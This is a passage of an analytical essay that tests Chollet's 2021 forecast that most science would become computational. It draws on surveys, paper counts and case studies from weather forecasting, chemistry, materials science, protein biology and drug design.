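These are early versions of the **surpassing claim**, that AI will do research better than the best human researchers. Musk's forecast is a version with a much earlier date. They are in tension with Chollet's advice that scientists learn to program.

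### The pushback in May 2021

It is unclear why a forty-year-old idea caused so much annoyance. The dispute is known mostly from Chollet's own recollection in 2026, and no reply by a named scientist has been found, so any account of what the critics thought is partly guesswork.

Six months before the thread, AlphaFold 2, a machine-learning system from Google's DeepMind, had won CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that is held every two years. Zenil and colleagues report that it scored above 90 out of 100 for about two-thirds of the proteins and was far more accurate than any earlier entry. One might have expected this to quieten people who doubted that computing mattered to biology, so the thread's timing seems odd at first.

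AlphaFold's success could just as easily have irritated scientists. McMahon (2022), in *AI is Ushering In a New Scientific Revolution*, wrote that AlphaFold had "far outpaced its human rivals". A reader replied that there were no human rivals, because CASP is a competition between algorithms, and that other teams had been using machine learning for years. On this view, DeepMind had entered an existing contest and built the best algorithm. Chollet's critics could have included a structural biologist who agreed with that reader and found it stale to hear in 2021 that her field was about to become computational. They could also have included an ecologist who thought the forecast unfounded because success with proteins proved very little about ecology.

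Some scientists also denied that machine learning produced scientific knowledge at all. In a tweet quoted by The Next Web in July 2018, the academic Simon DeDeo called it an amazing feat of engineering but "not science", and wrote that it had given "no more insight than we had twenty years ago". The OECD essay makes a milder complaint about AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's final shape without explaining much about how the protein folds. It also warns that funders may stop paying for the basic research if they decide that the problem is solved. A scientist could therefore object to the forecast even if she expects it to come true.

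The phrase "branch of computer science" sounds as if computer science will absorb the other sciences. A chemist who fits a straight line to her spectra is clearly doing chemistry, and using a neural network instead doesn't obviously change that. Chollet asked readers in a later post not to take him literally, but people often respond to the first post.

Scientists had the same argument in 2024, when the Nobel Prize in Physics went to pioneers of neural networks and half of the chemistry prize went to AlphaFold's creators. In Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*, the physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi welcomed the physics award, saying physics was "becoming wider and wider". In his description, physics is expanding to include machine learning.

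## How far have computing and AI spread through the sciences?

The claim that most of what scientists do will require computing is easier to test than whether physics is absorbing computer science or the other way round, which is mostly an argument about labels. The claim was already close to true in Britain in 2014 if computing includes any kind of software. In 2024, AI methods appeared in about one in ten papers in the physical sciences and engineering and in fewer than one in twenty elsewhere, so the claim was still far from true if only machine learning counts.

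### A score for the forecast

Suppose a field $i$ has $n_i$ active researchers, and $d_i$ of them could not do their work without computing. The field's score is

$$s_i = \frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

and the forecast holds if $s_i$ reaches some threshold $T$ in nearly every field. Chollet gave no threshold. Half is a natural lenient choice, since the claim is about *most* of what scientists do, and 80% will serve as a strict one. Each field counts once, so geology matters as much as medicine, which is many times larger. That fits Chollet's wording, "nearly every branch".

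"Could not" also needs a definition. An astronomer could measure images by eye, as people once did with photographic plates, but she would get through very few, so in practice the test is whether the work would be feasible.

### British researchers and their software

Hettrick (2014), in *It's impossible to conduct research without software*, reported a survey of how much researchers rely on software. He was deputy director of the Software Sustainability Institute, a British body that helps researchers with software. He and his colleagues invited 1,000 randomly chosen researchers at each of 15 research-intensive universities, and 417 of the 15,000 replied. They defined research software as anything that generates, processes or analyses results for publication, from a few lines of home-made code to a commercial package. Word processors and web searches did not count. Of those who replied,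 92% used research software and 69% said their work would not be practical without it.

So British research as a whole passed the lenient threshold in 2014 but failed the strict one. The nearest thing to data on separate fields is a breakdown by main funder, which covers use but not dependence. Use was between about 87% and 100% for every funder except the Arts and Humanities Research Council, whose remit includes archaeology, where it was 60%.

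If the same fraction of users depend on their software in every group, that fraction is $0.69 / 0.92 = 0.75$, and multiplying each group's rate of use by it gives an estimate of dependence. The estimate is $0.60 \times 0.75 = 45\%$ for the arts and humanities and between 65% and 75% for the other groups. A threshold of 50% excludes only the arts and humanities, so most people would say that "nearly every" group passes, but no group passes at 80%.

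These scores are rough. A physicist who uses software is probably more likely to depend on it than a historian who does, so the assumption overstates the historian's dependence and understates the physicist's. The arts and humanities group was probably only a couple of dozen people, and one or two different answers would have moved it past the threshold. Of those invited, 97% did not reply, and people who care about software were presumably more likely to answer, so 69% may be too high.

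The share of researchers who wrote software varied far more between funders. It was 56% overall, but 93% among those funded by the council for particle physics and astronomy, 90% for environmental science and 79% for engineering and the physical sciences. It was around half for most other funders, 31% for the National Institute for Health Research and 10% for the arts and humanities.

Two other studies, one from before the thread and one from just after it, also suggest that software is widely used in research. Udit Nangia and Daniel Katz looked at 40 papers that Nature published in early 2016 and found that 32 mentioned software, according to Distant Reader's *Software matters*. *Software and skills for research computing in the UK* (Barker, Breitmoser and colleagues, 2023) reports on a study that ran from December 2021 to August 2022, in which 85% of 405 respondents called software essential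 to their research.

The difference between 69% and 85% can't be read as a rise, because Barker and colleagues were looking for people who use or support research computing and did not directly invite researchers funded by the arts and social science councils. They also misworded most of their main batch of emails, which seemed to be meant only for researchers in engineering and the physical sciences. When asked which data, software or computing skill they would most like to gain, 20% of the 286 people who answered named machine learning, AI or data mining. This was the most common answer, which suggests that many people had yet to learn these skills even in a group chosen for its interest in computing.

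### Counting papers that use AI

For machine learning there is no equivalent of Hettrick's question, so the best evidence comes from counting papers.

The simplest way to measure AI's spread is to search papers for AI terms. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) started with a few obvious terms such as "deep neural network" and used a language model to find words that appear in similar contexts in AI papers. They then asked AI specialists to remove misleading terms such as "ML", which can also mean millilitre. They searched about 77 million abstracts from 20 fields and labelled a paper "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained any of the remaining terms. The share of AI-engaged papers rose roughly thirteenfold from 1985 to 2022, when it reached nearly 9%.

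This definition counts a philosopher who writes about the ethics of AI as AI-engaged. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) tried to count only works that use AI as a method. They ran an LLM over the abstracts of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024. The LLM first copied out the sentences about method, then listed the methods and labelled each one as AI or not, which made a passing mention of AI less likely to count. They checked its labels against ones people had agreed on for a sample of 911 abstracts. Of the works the LLM labelled as using AI, 83% did, and it found 96% of all the works that used AI.

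Castro-Torres and colleagues divided the number of works using AI by the number that reported any method. Computer science had the highest share in 2024, at 23.5%. Neuroscience reached 10%, while ecology, education, and the arts and humanities were all below 1%. Chemistry and materials science had the lowest shares in the physical sciences, but these were still higher than the shares in most fields outside the physical sciences.

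Abstracts often omit the use of AI. The same team found AI in 7.6% of about 348,000 PLOS One articles when they analysed the methods sections, compared with 2.1% when they analysed only the abstracts. The table scales up each domain's 2024 figure by the gap found in PLOS One.

| Domain | AI methods in abstracts, 2024 | Full-text figure ÷ abstract figure | Scaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sciences and engineering | 10.7% | 3.4 | 36% |
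| Life sciences | 4.4% | 4.4 | 20% |
| Social sciences and humanities | 2.8% | 4.7 | 13% |
| Health sciences | 3.8% | 3.0 | 11% |

The scaled estimates are on the high side, because PLOS One publishes mostly quantitative work and because the gap between abstracts and full texts was smaller in recent years than over the whole period.

These figures are also shares of papers, while the score measures researchers, but they give a rough upper limit for it. If half of a field's researchers could do nothing without machine learning, and published as much as their colleagues, at least half of the field's papers would use it. No domain reaches half. Among single fields, computer science would reach about 80% after scaling, and control engineering might pass 50%. So with machine learning in place of software, the forecast fails at both thresholds, including the lenient one that it met for software.

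Newer figures are higher but still small. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences for 2025, which is 6.8% of the total and 26% more papers than the year before. Earth science had the highest share at 8.8%, followed by the life sciences at 6.5% and the physical sciences at 5.8%. (The physical sciences come last here but first in the table above mainly because Castro-Torres and colleagues included computer science and engineering in that group.) If the total number of papers also grows by a few per cent a year, the AI share is rising by about a fifth annually. At that rate it would reach 50% in about 2036, in the middle of Chollet's window. This is a reason not to dismiss the forecast, but little more, because the share can't keep growing at that rate indefinitely and the figures count papers that mention AI.

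Some popular figures are harder to interpret. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) reports that the number of papers referring to AI in Nature's family of journals rose more than seventyfold between 2015 and 2025, to over 16,000 a year. Without the total number of papers, we can't tell how much of that rise came from the publisher's growth. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) instead counts how many of 12.8 million papers outside computer science cite at least one AI paper. That would include a sociology paper that cites an AI paper to criticise it, and miss a chemistry paper that uses a standard AI package without citing any AI paper.

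Duede and colleagues also found that as AI papers spread to more of each field's journals, their content grew more like that of AI papers in computer science and less like the rest of their own field. This is the best evidence for Chollet's forecast taken literally, that nearly every science will become a "branch of computer science", though he disowned that reading. The finding applies only to the AI papers, which were a small minority in 2022.

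### How bold was the forecast in 2021?

If all software counts, Chollet's forecast was hardly bold, because what he predicted had already happened in most fields at least seven years earlier. Hettrick wrote in *Researchers both rely on software* (October 2014) that, with few exceptions, every significant advance of the previous 30 years would have been impossible without software. His job was to promote research software, but his survey largely supports the claim.

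Chollet's forecast was very bold if only machine learning counts, because a year after his thread fewer than one paper in ten even mentioned AI.

Chollet's standard falls between these, because he named simulation and big data analysis as well as machine learning. The closest available figure is probably the share of researchers who wrote software, though it leaves out people who run simulations that others have written. By that measure, physics and environmental science already met his standard in 2014, while medicine and the humanities were far from it. His forecast was therefore risky mainly because it covered "nearly every" science.

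### Hao and colleagues: faster careers, narrower topics

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied how adopting AI affects scientists and science as a whole. They analyzed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, leaving out computer science and mathematics, where people develop AI methods.

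To find the AI papers, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, in two rounds. In the first, the positive examples were papers from eight AI journals and conferences, and the negative examples were a random 1% of the rest. They then used the trained model to find other journals and conferences that published mainly AI papers, and trained it again with papers from those as the positive examples. One version of the model read titles and another read abstracts, and they averaged the two versions' results.

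Twelve specialists checked the results on 1,320 papers, with three of them judging each paper. The model's F1 score was 0.875. F1 combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged papers that really are AI papers) and recall $R$ (the share of AI papers that the model flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. With so few flagged, even a low false-positive rate matters. If the model wrongly flagged one in 500 non-AI papers, about 82,000 of the flagged papers, over a quarter, would be false positives. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten AI papers, so the F1 score is based either on very few AI papers or on a sample with extra ones added, which overstates the model's precision.

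The definition of AI is also broad. One of the most common methods among the flagged papers was principal component analysis, which Castro-Torres and colleagues list as an ordinary statistical technique. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), a study that reused the model, notes that the model flags papers about AI as well as papers that use it.

Individual scientists appear to benefit greatly from using AI. Those who used it published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it were expected to become project leaders (defined as the last author of a paper) after 7.33 years rather than 8.70. AI papers had smaller teams, with an average of 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 on other papers.

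Some of this gap would appear even if AI were useless. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted scientists as AI users if they had published any AI paper, so prolific scientists were more likely to qualify. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of being an AI paper, a scientist with 100 papers would have a 53% chance of counting as an AI user, and a scientist with ten papers only a 7% chance. Hao and colleagues found that the gap remained among scientists with similar early careers, which partly addresses this problem, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

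Their other main result is that AI papers cover a narrower range of subjects. They used a second language model to give each paper a position in a 768-dimensional space, in which papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the "knowledge extent" of batches of papers, which is roughly the diameter of the region each batch covers. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The availability of data seemed to explain the gap best, because scientists use AI where there is plenty of data. Funding and the prior popularity of a topic made almost no difference.

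The nearly 5% difference in topic range is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so science as a whole can't have narrowed by anywhere near 5%. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, took the finding to mean that the range of topics under study shrinks by nearly 5%, and the original paper's abstract is worded similarly.

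Some of the narrowing may also come from the method. Hao and colleagues used the wording of titles and abstracts both to identify AI papers and to map all the papers. Papers that share neural-network vocabulary will lie closer together on such a map even if one is about earthquakes and another about tumours. The citation result does not have this weakness. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. The researchers call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular problem without building on each other's work.

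*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) reports contrary evidence on originality. The study excluded papers that only discuss AI, and scored over a million papers on novelty and citations combined. Depending on the measure, papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top tenth. Those that applied an existing AI model did best at combining old ideas in unusual ways, while those that modified a model for their own problem did relatively better at introducing new concepts. The two studies can both be right, since papers can be individually inventive and still concentrate in the same few areas. But Castro-Torres and colleagues consider the extra citations unwarranted, and found higher retraction rates for AI papers everywhere except in some of the physical sciences and engineering.

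The career figures matter more to the forecast than the narrowing does. Scientists have a reason to use AI, whether or not their questions call for it, if it brings citations and early promotion or if they believe it does.

### What researchers say they use

These counts would miss a biologist who asks a chatbot to explain a statistical test or has a coding agent write her analysis. Scientists rarely report such use, so learning about it requires asking them. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) covers 75,172 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 disclosed AI help with the writing.

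Survey estimates of how many researchers use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In 2025 the publisher Elsevier found that 58% of 3,200 researchers used AI, according to Cursor's *Elsevier reports*. The same year, its rival Wiley found that 84% of more than 2,400 researchers did, according to Digital Scholarship's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* (2025). Wiley's 84% included any use at all, while 62% used AI for research and publication tasks, up from 45% a year earlier. That 62% is close to Elsevier's result.

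Survey results also depend on who responds. Chugunova and colleagues (2026), in *Who uses AI in research, and for what?*, invited everyone at two large German research organisations to take a survey in June 2024. The 6,215 researchers who completed it were broadly representative of the two organisations. Nature sampled less carefully for *Scientists have a bad case of AI FOMO* (2026), posting a poll on its website, on social media and in a newsletter. Of the 1,907 scientists who replied, 25% used AI daily and 34% never did. Open polls tend to attract people with strong feelings, and nearly half of these respondents felt negative about AI, so the 34% may overstate the share of scientists who never use it.

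The largest of these surveys, by Springer Nature, received 10,480 replies from 12 disciplines in March 2026. Its press release, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that nearly half of respondents often used AI to gather information and edit text. The figure was about 48% among those with under three years' experience and 34% among those with 20 years or more. General-purpose models made up 75.9% of the tools that respondents named. Much of the AI use in these surveys is therefore help with reading and writing, rather than the simulations and large datasets that Chollet had in mind.

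Researchers can also use AI often without depending on it. Someone who edits her abstracts with a chatbot every day could go back to editing them herself. But a researcher who never uses AI can't depend on it, so the surveys give another upper limit on the share who do. In Nature's poll that limit is 66%. If every user were dependent, that would pass the lenient threshold but not the strict one.

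Researchers' expectations of AI have changed more than their use of it. In 2023, more than half of the 1,600 researchers who answered an earlier Nature survey thought AI tools would be "very important" or "essential" to their field within a decade (Library Learning Space, 2023). In the 2026 poll, nearly 60% felt they would be left behind if they didn't use AI. Chollet gave scientists a similar warning about computing skills in 2021.

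### Two Nobel prizes and the Genesis Mission

John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for their pioneering work on neural networks. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who created AlphaFold, shared that year's chemistry prize with David Baker, who won for protein design. In *Introductory Notes*, Manyika (2026) treats the awards as part of a wider recognition that a new era of AI for science has arrived, and notes that universities, national laboratories and governments have set up programmes in the field. He also discloses that he leads research teams in this area.

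A Nobel prize is a poor measure of how scientists work. It honours at most three people in a subject each year, and a committee could choose a computational discovery in a field where hardly anybody computes. In *From software to reality?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire objected more sharply, asking whether Hinton's work had led to many new breakthroughs in physics and whether Hassabis's had led to actual advances in chemistry. He was too harsh about chemistry. Manyika reports that more than 3.3 million scientists have used AlphaFold's predicted structures, which is better evidence of spread than the prize.

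The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for using AI in research, had grown to nearly 300 projects in a year by November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science* page, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The number of projects depends on what the department chooses to fund, and laboratories that want the money have a strong incentive to include AI in their proposals. Darío Gil, the under secretary in charge, cited a simulation of the electricity grid that runs 1,000 times faster with AI. He also wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade, a goal that goes beyond Chollet's forecast.

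## What has changed inside physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and archaeology?

In weather forecasting, machine-learning models now make smaller errors on most measures than one of the world's leading physics-based simulations. In medicine, a chemist can design a drug on a computer, but testing it on patients still takes as long as testing any other drug. Elsewhere, the amount of change falls between these extremes and varies even within a single field.

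### Physics

In weather forecasting, machine learning replaced one kind of computation with another. This part of physics was already computational by the 1980s, when Kenneth Wilson used it to explain why scientists would want bigger computers.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a simulation of the kind Wilson described, called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). On 25 February 2025 it put a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into service beside the IFS. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, describe how it works. In outline, a forecast goes like this:

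1. Satellites, balloons and ground stations supply observations. ECMWF combines them with a recent IFS forecast to estimate the present state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call the analysis.
2. AIFS takes the current analysis and the one from six hours earlier. Each includes wind, temperature and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere, plus conditions at the surface, on a grid with points roughly 28 km apart.
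3. A neural network $f$ calculates the state six hours ahead, $\hat{x}_{t+6} = f(x_t, x_{t-6})$.
4. The program feeds that result back in as the new present. Forty rounds make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

ECMWF first trained the network to predict six hours ahead in ERA5, the centre's reconstruction of past weather, using the years 1979 to 2022. It then trained the network to forecast from its own output, up to 12 steps in a row, so that small errors would not build up too quickly. The training took about three days on part of a supercomputer.

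AIFS is only partly a surrogate model. ERA5 blends simulation with real observations, so a model that learns from it can become more accurate than the simulation. But nobody gave the network the laws of physics, and an early version sometimes forecast negative rainfall. Moldovan and colleagues fixed this by passing the rainfall output through the function $\max(0, x)$. The model also sometimes forecast more convective rain (the kind that comes from rising warm air) than total rain. They fixed this by making the network predict convective rain as a fraction of the total. Both fixes are simple, but they required knowledge of the physical limits on rainfall.

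Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors for forecasts several days ahead are typically 5% to 15% smaller than the IFS's. For rain, the improvement amounts to between half a day and a day of extra warning. AIFS also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones better, but it underestimates their strength.

Weak storms are an expected result of the training. The basic version of AIFS learns by minimising its squared error, which favours predicting an average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 34°C or 42°C. The forecast $f$ that minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(34-f)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(42-f)^2$ is 38°C. If the local record is 40°C, the model will not forecast a record, although there is an even chance of one.

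This matters for a dispute about forecasting extreme weather that ran through 2026. Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models with ECMWF's simulation and found that the AI models underestimated both how often records fell and by how much. They concluded that such models have difficulty predicting weather beyond what is in their training data. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) replied that the three models each produced a single, averaged forecast, so they would have underestimated records anyway. A fairer test uses an ensemble, a set of forecasts that covers the range of possible outcomes.

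*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied that test to heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. Forecasters usually correct the raw simulation statistically before using it, and the corrected IFS did about as well as the AI on this measure but worse on scores that also penalise false alarms. At predicting three days ahead whether a record would be broken, the corrected IFS was 14% better than the raw simulation, and WeatherNext 2 was 24% better.

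Van Velthoven and colleagues also found AI ahead for record heat and cold, but its advantage for wind shrank with larger records and longer forecasts. Neither study included AIFS, but they make it hard to argue that AI weather models in general fail when the weather exceeds past records.

AIFS still depends on the IFS, which helps produce the analysis from which AIFS starts. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that, in tests, the new analysis from the 2026 IFS upgrade increased the old AIFS's errors in temperature near the ground by up to 20%. The second version of AIFS, which went live with the upgrade on 12 May, needed further training on the new analysis. *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction* (Pinnington, 2026) introduces ECMWF's work on models that forecast directly from observations. If these models succeed,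 forecasters could start a forecast without the simulation, but they would need satellites and balloons just as much as they do now.

Weather forecasts are unusually easy to compare fairly, because the outcome is known within days. Many other surrogate models have faced much less demanding tests. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluids and related systems. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 had compared their model with a weak competitor.

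Two mistakes were common in the papers. Some compared a rough machine-learning answer with a very precise simulation that would have run much faster at lower precision. Others used a slow standard method when a far better one existed. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, which did better than machine learning in seven. One claimed thousandfold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown. Another shrank to sevenfold, which is still useful. Their search ended in April 2023 and left out weather, so the review is no reason to doubt AIFS.

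Newer work suggests that the answer depends on how much precision a physicist needs. In Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, the test problems were underground flow, a two-dimensional fluid, and air pressure on the surface of a vehicle. Machine learning was faster in all three at low to moderate accuracy, and the standard methods won in all three at high accuracy. Huang and Stuart also deliberately ignored the cost of building the surrogate. If $C_{\text{data}}$ is the cost of producing the training data, $C_{\text{train}}$ the cost of training, and $C_{\text{sim}}$ and $C_{\text{ML}}$ the costs of one run of each method, the surrogate saves money only after

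$$N > \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{C_{\text{sim}} - C_{\text{ML}}}$$

runs. A surrogate trained on 1,000 new simulations must therefore answer more than 1,000 questions before it saves anything, even if training and running it are free. An engineer comparing millions of car shapes will get there easily. A physicist who wants to simulate one particular explosion never will. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) describes a method whose training cost as much as about 5.7 million runs of the standard solver.

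Surrogates may matter most where the full simulation is infeasible. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes work by Shirley Ho of the Flatiron Institute, who trained a network on a simulation of a small cube of the universe. Physicists could then join many such cubes together, change their assumptions about dark matter, and see whether the galaxies that form look like real ones, which they need telescopes to observe.

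### Chemistry

Chemists also want to speed up density functional theory (DFT) calculations. DFT is the standard way to calculate a molecule's energy from quantum mechanics, using the overall density of its electrons. The computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long.

In 2025, researchers at Meta and many universities and laboratories released Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a dataset for training models to imitate DFT. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 100 million calculations covering 83 elements and systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a single processor core. Meta ran nearly all of this computing on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

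A chemist can use a model trained on this dataset to simulate how molecules move:

1. She enters the element and position of every atom, along with the total electric charge and spin (which depends on how many electrons are unpaired).
2. The model passes information between neighbouring atoms and calculates the total energy $E$.
3. The program finds the force on each atom from how the energy changes as the atom moves, $F_i = -\partial E / \partial x_i$.
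4. It moves the atoms a tiny distance, using much the same kind of update as a planet simulation, and goes back to step 2.

Machine learning replaces the quantum calculation in step 2. Newton's laws of motion still do the rest.

Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol) because a reaction's rate depends exponentially on the height of its energy barrier. At room temperature, an error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier height changes the predicted rate about fivefold, and an error of 5 kcal/mol changes it more than 4,000-fold. The table gives the smallest and largest average errors among the models that Levine and colleagues trained on the full dataset.

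| Task | Average error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|
| Comparing the shapes one molecule can take | 0.1–0.3 |
| Adding or removing a proton | 0.5–1.2 |
| Interaction of a small molecule with a protein | 0.5–6.9 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 3.2–7.8 |
| Changing the spin | 5.7–10.1 |
| Forces between distant molecules (energy error) | 0.7–9.7 |

The best models are good enough for ordinary organic molecules but not for much of the chemistry of metals, where charge and spin matter most. Newer designs have reduced some of the errors. One described in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (2026) stayed accurate as molecules moved apart, while two earlier models became much less accurate.

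All these errors are measured against DFT, which is itself an approximation. *DFT Accuracy on Crystal Structure Prediction with Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) points out that the version of DFT used for OMol25 makes molecules attract each other slightly too strongly, and that a model trained on it has the same bias. More training on the same calculations can't remove that bias.

Reactions are harder still. To find out how fast a reaction goes, chemists look for its transition state, the arrangement of atoms at the top of the energy barrier. In *Reliable and Efficient Automated Transition-State Searches with Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2026), models trained on OMol25 succeeded in 91.8% of searches, compared with 84.5% for other models. But real molecules do not always follow the easiest path over the barrier. Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *A System-Independent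 Metadynamics Strategy for Reactive Training Data* that models that did well on standard tests, including one trained on OMol25, had errors several times larger once the molecules strayed from that path.

Jiang and colleagues blamed the training data, most of which came from close to the easiest paths. They built a dataset of 1.8 million arrangements that covered more of the area around those paths, and a model trained on it kept its errors below 1 kcal/mol for a restricted class of organic reactions. It did better on this problem than models trained on OMol25, a dataset more than 50 times larger, because the team knew what data was missing.

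Claims about new materials have been more controversial. Google DeepMind's GNoME model predicted 2.2 million crystals, about 380,000 of which should be stable, according to *AI4X Roadmap* (2025). Making one can take months of laboratory work. A team in Berkeley tried to speed this up with A-Lab, in which software plans the experiments and robots mix and heat the powders. The team originally claimed that A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

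The dispute was about how the team knew what it had made. A-Lab's instrument shone X-rays at each powder, and software matched the resulting pattern to a predicted crystal. But a mixture of two known crystals can give a pattern that resembles that of a single new one. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned the automatic matching and pointed out that the predictions neglected disorder. In many real crystals, atoms of two elements share the same positions roughly at random, while the predicted crystals give every atom its own place. A crystal identified as new and ordered may therefore be a known disordered one. They concluded that "no new materials have been discovered in that work", in a passage that 404 Media quotes.

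A-Lab's creators published a correction in January 2026. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the corrected result as 36 compounds made from 57 targets, with another four inconclusive. The correction also limits "new" to compounds that were new to the platform that made the predictions. Making 36 requested compounds in 17 days is still impressive, but it differs from discovering 41 materials.

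How new AI-proposed materials are depends on whether one compares their formulas or their structures. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared a sample of GNoME's proposals with crystals that experimenters have reported since 1980 and found no matching chemical formulas. Some of the proposals combined six metals, and may lack precedent only because nobody has a reason to make them. Yet Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, argue that AI has so far found new compositions within known families of structure, rather than new kinds of structure. Chemists can now obtain more candidates in an afternoon than they could make in a lifetime, so the hard part is choosing which ones to make.

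### Biology

AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that link to form it. Manyika traces the problem to Christian Anfinsen, who argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the sequence fully determines the shape. A typical protein could fold in so many ways that a computer can't try them all. Manyika writes that AlphaFold learned the "grammar" of biology from data, which is true but wrongly suggests that the program started from nothing.

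AlphaFold 2, the version that won the CASP contest in 2020, relies on biological knowledge from the first step:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences, often from other species, and lines them up position by position.
2. The network looks for positions that tend to change together. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one larger may survive only when the other becomes smaller. Paired changes are therefore a clue that two positions are close, even if they are far apart in the sequence.
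3. The network builds up an estimate of how each pair of positions relates in space. Its design encourages consistency among groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
4. A final part of the network places the amino acids in three dimensions. The program repeats the process several times, then gives the coordinates along with a confidence score for each position.

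Biologists had used paired mutations to predict contacts well before AlphaFold. They had also spent decades determining protein structures with X-rays and other instruments, and DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the public archive of those structures. AlphaFold's success depended on this unusually good groundwork as well as on far better machine learning than anyone had applied to the problem before.

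DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. For many of them, a biologist can look up in seconds a structure that might once have taken months of laboratory work to determine, if she could determine it at all. She still needs an experiment when the prediction's confidence score is low, when a small chemical change might alter the shape, or when she wants to know how the protein moves. The structure also doesn't show everything the protein does in a living cell.

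David Baker's group worked in the opposite direction, starting with the job they wanted a protein to do, such as attaching to a particular site on a virus. They used a model that begins with random coordinates and gradually removes the randomness until a suitable shape remains. Researchers still have to make each protein and test it in the laboratory, but Manyika reports that the share of designs that worked rose by orders of magnitude compared with earlier methods.

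LeCun, in his conversation with Manyika, notes that the models that work well for proteins are specialised. He says AI might in future produce predictive models of whole cells, or of the chains of reactions inside them. This is difficult because no archive covers all the possible combinations of genes, cell types and times. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which makes some 200 million possible pairs to switch off, and the outcome can differ between a liver cell and a neuron, and between an hour later and a day later.

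A biologist can also make a decent guess at the effect of switching off two genes together without any deep learning. She measures how the cell responds when she switches off each gene alone, then adds the two responses. A complicated model is worth having only if it improves on that sum, which it can do only where the genes interact. She can find those cases only by testing pairs, so there is little data for the model where it would be most useful.

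### Medicine

A drug often works by lodging in a pocket on a protein, so the methods from chemistry and biology can help to design one. A chemist takes the protein's shape from an experiment or from AlphaFold, and a program proposes small molecules that might fit. For each one it can estimate the interaction energy,

$$E_{\text{interaction}} = E_{\text{pocket + molecule}} - E_{\text{pocket}} - E_{\text{molecule}}.$$

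The chemist then makes the most promising molecules and tests them.

The calculation is a useful filter, but it omits the water that competes for the same pocket in the body and the constant changes in both molecules' shapes. Levine and colleagues therefore treat the interaction energy as a stand-in for the real strength of binding, which takes much longer to calculate. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the binding strength changes the predicted concentration of drug needed about fivefold, and most of the models in the table above had larger errors on the interaction energy alone. Strong binding also doesn't show that the drug is safe, that it reaches the right organ, or that blocking this protein helps the patient.

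Doctors find those things out in trials, and the arithmetic of a trial is the same however the drug was designed. Suppose researchers compare a drug with a placebo. If the drug changes the outcome by $\delta$ on average, and patients' outcomes vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

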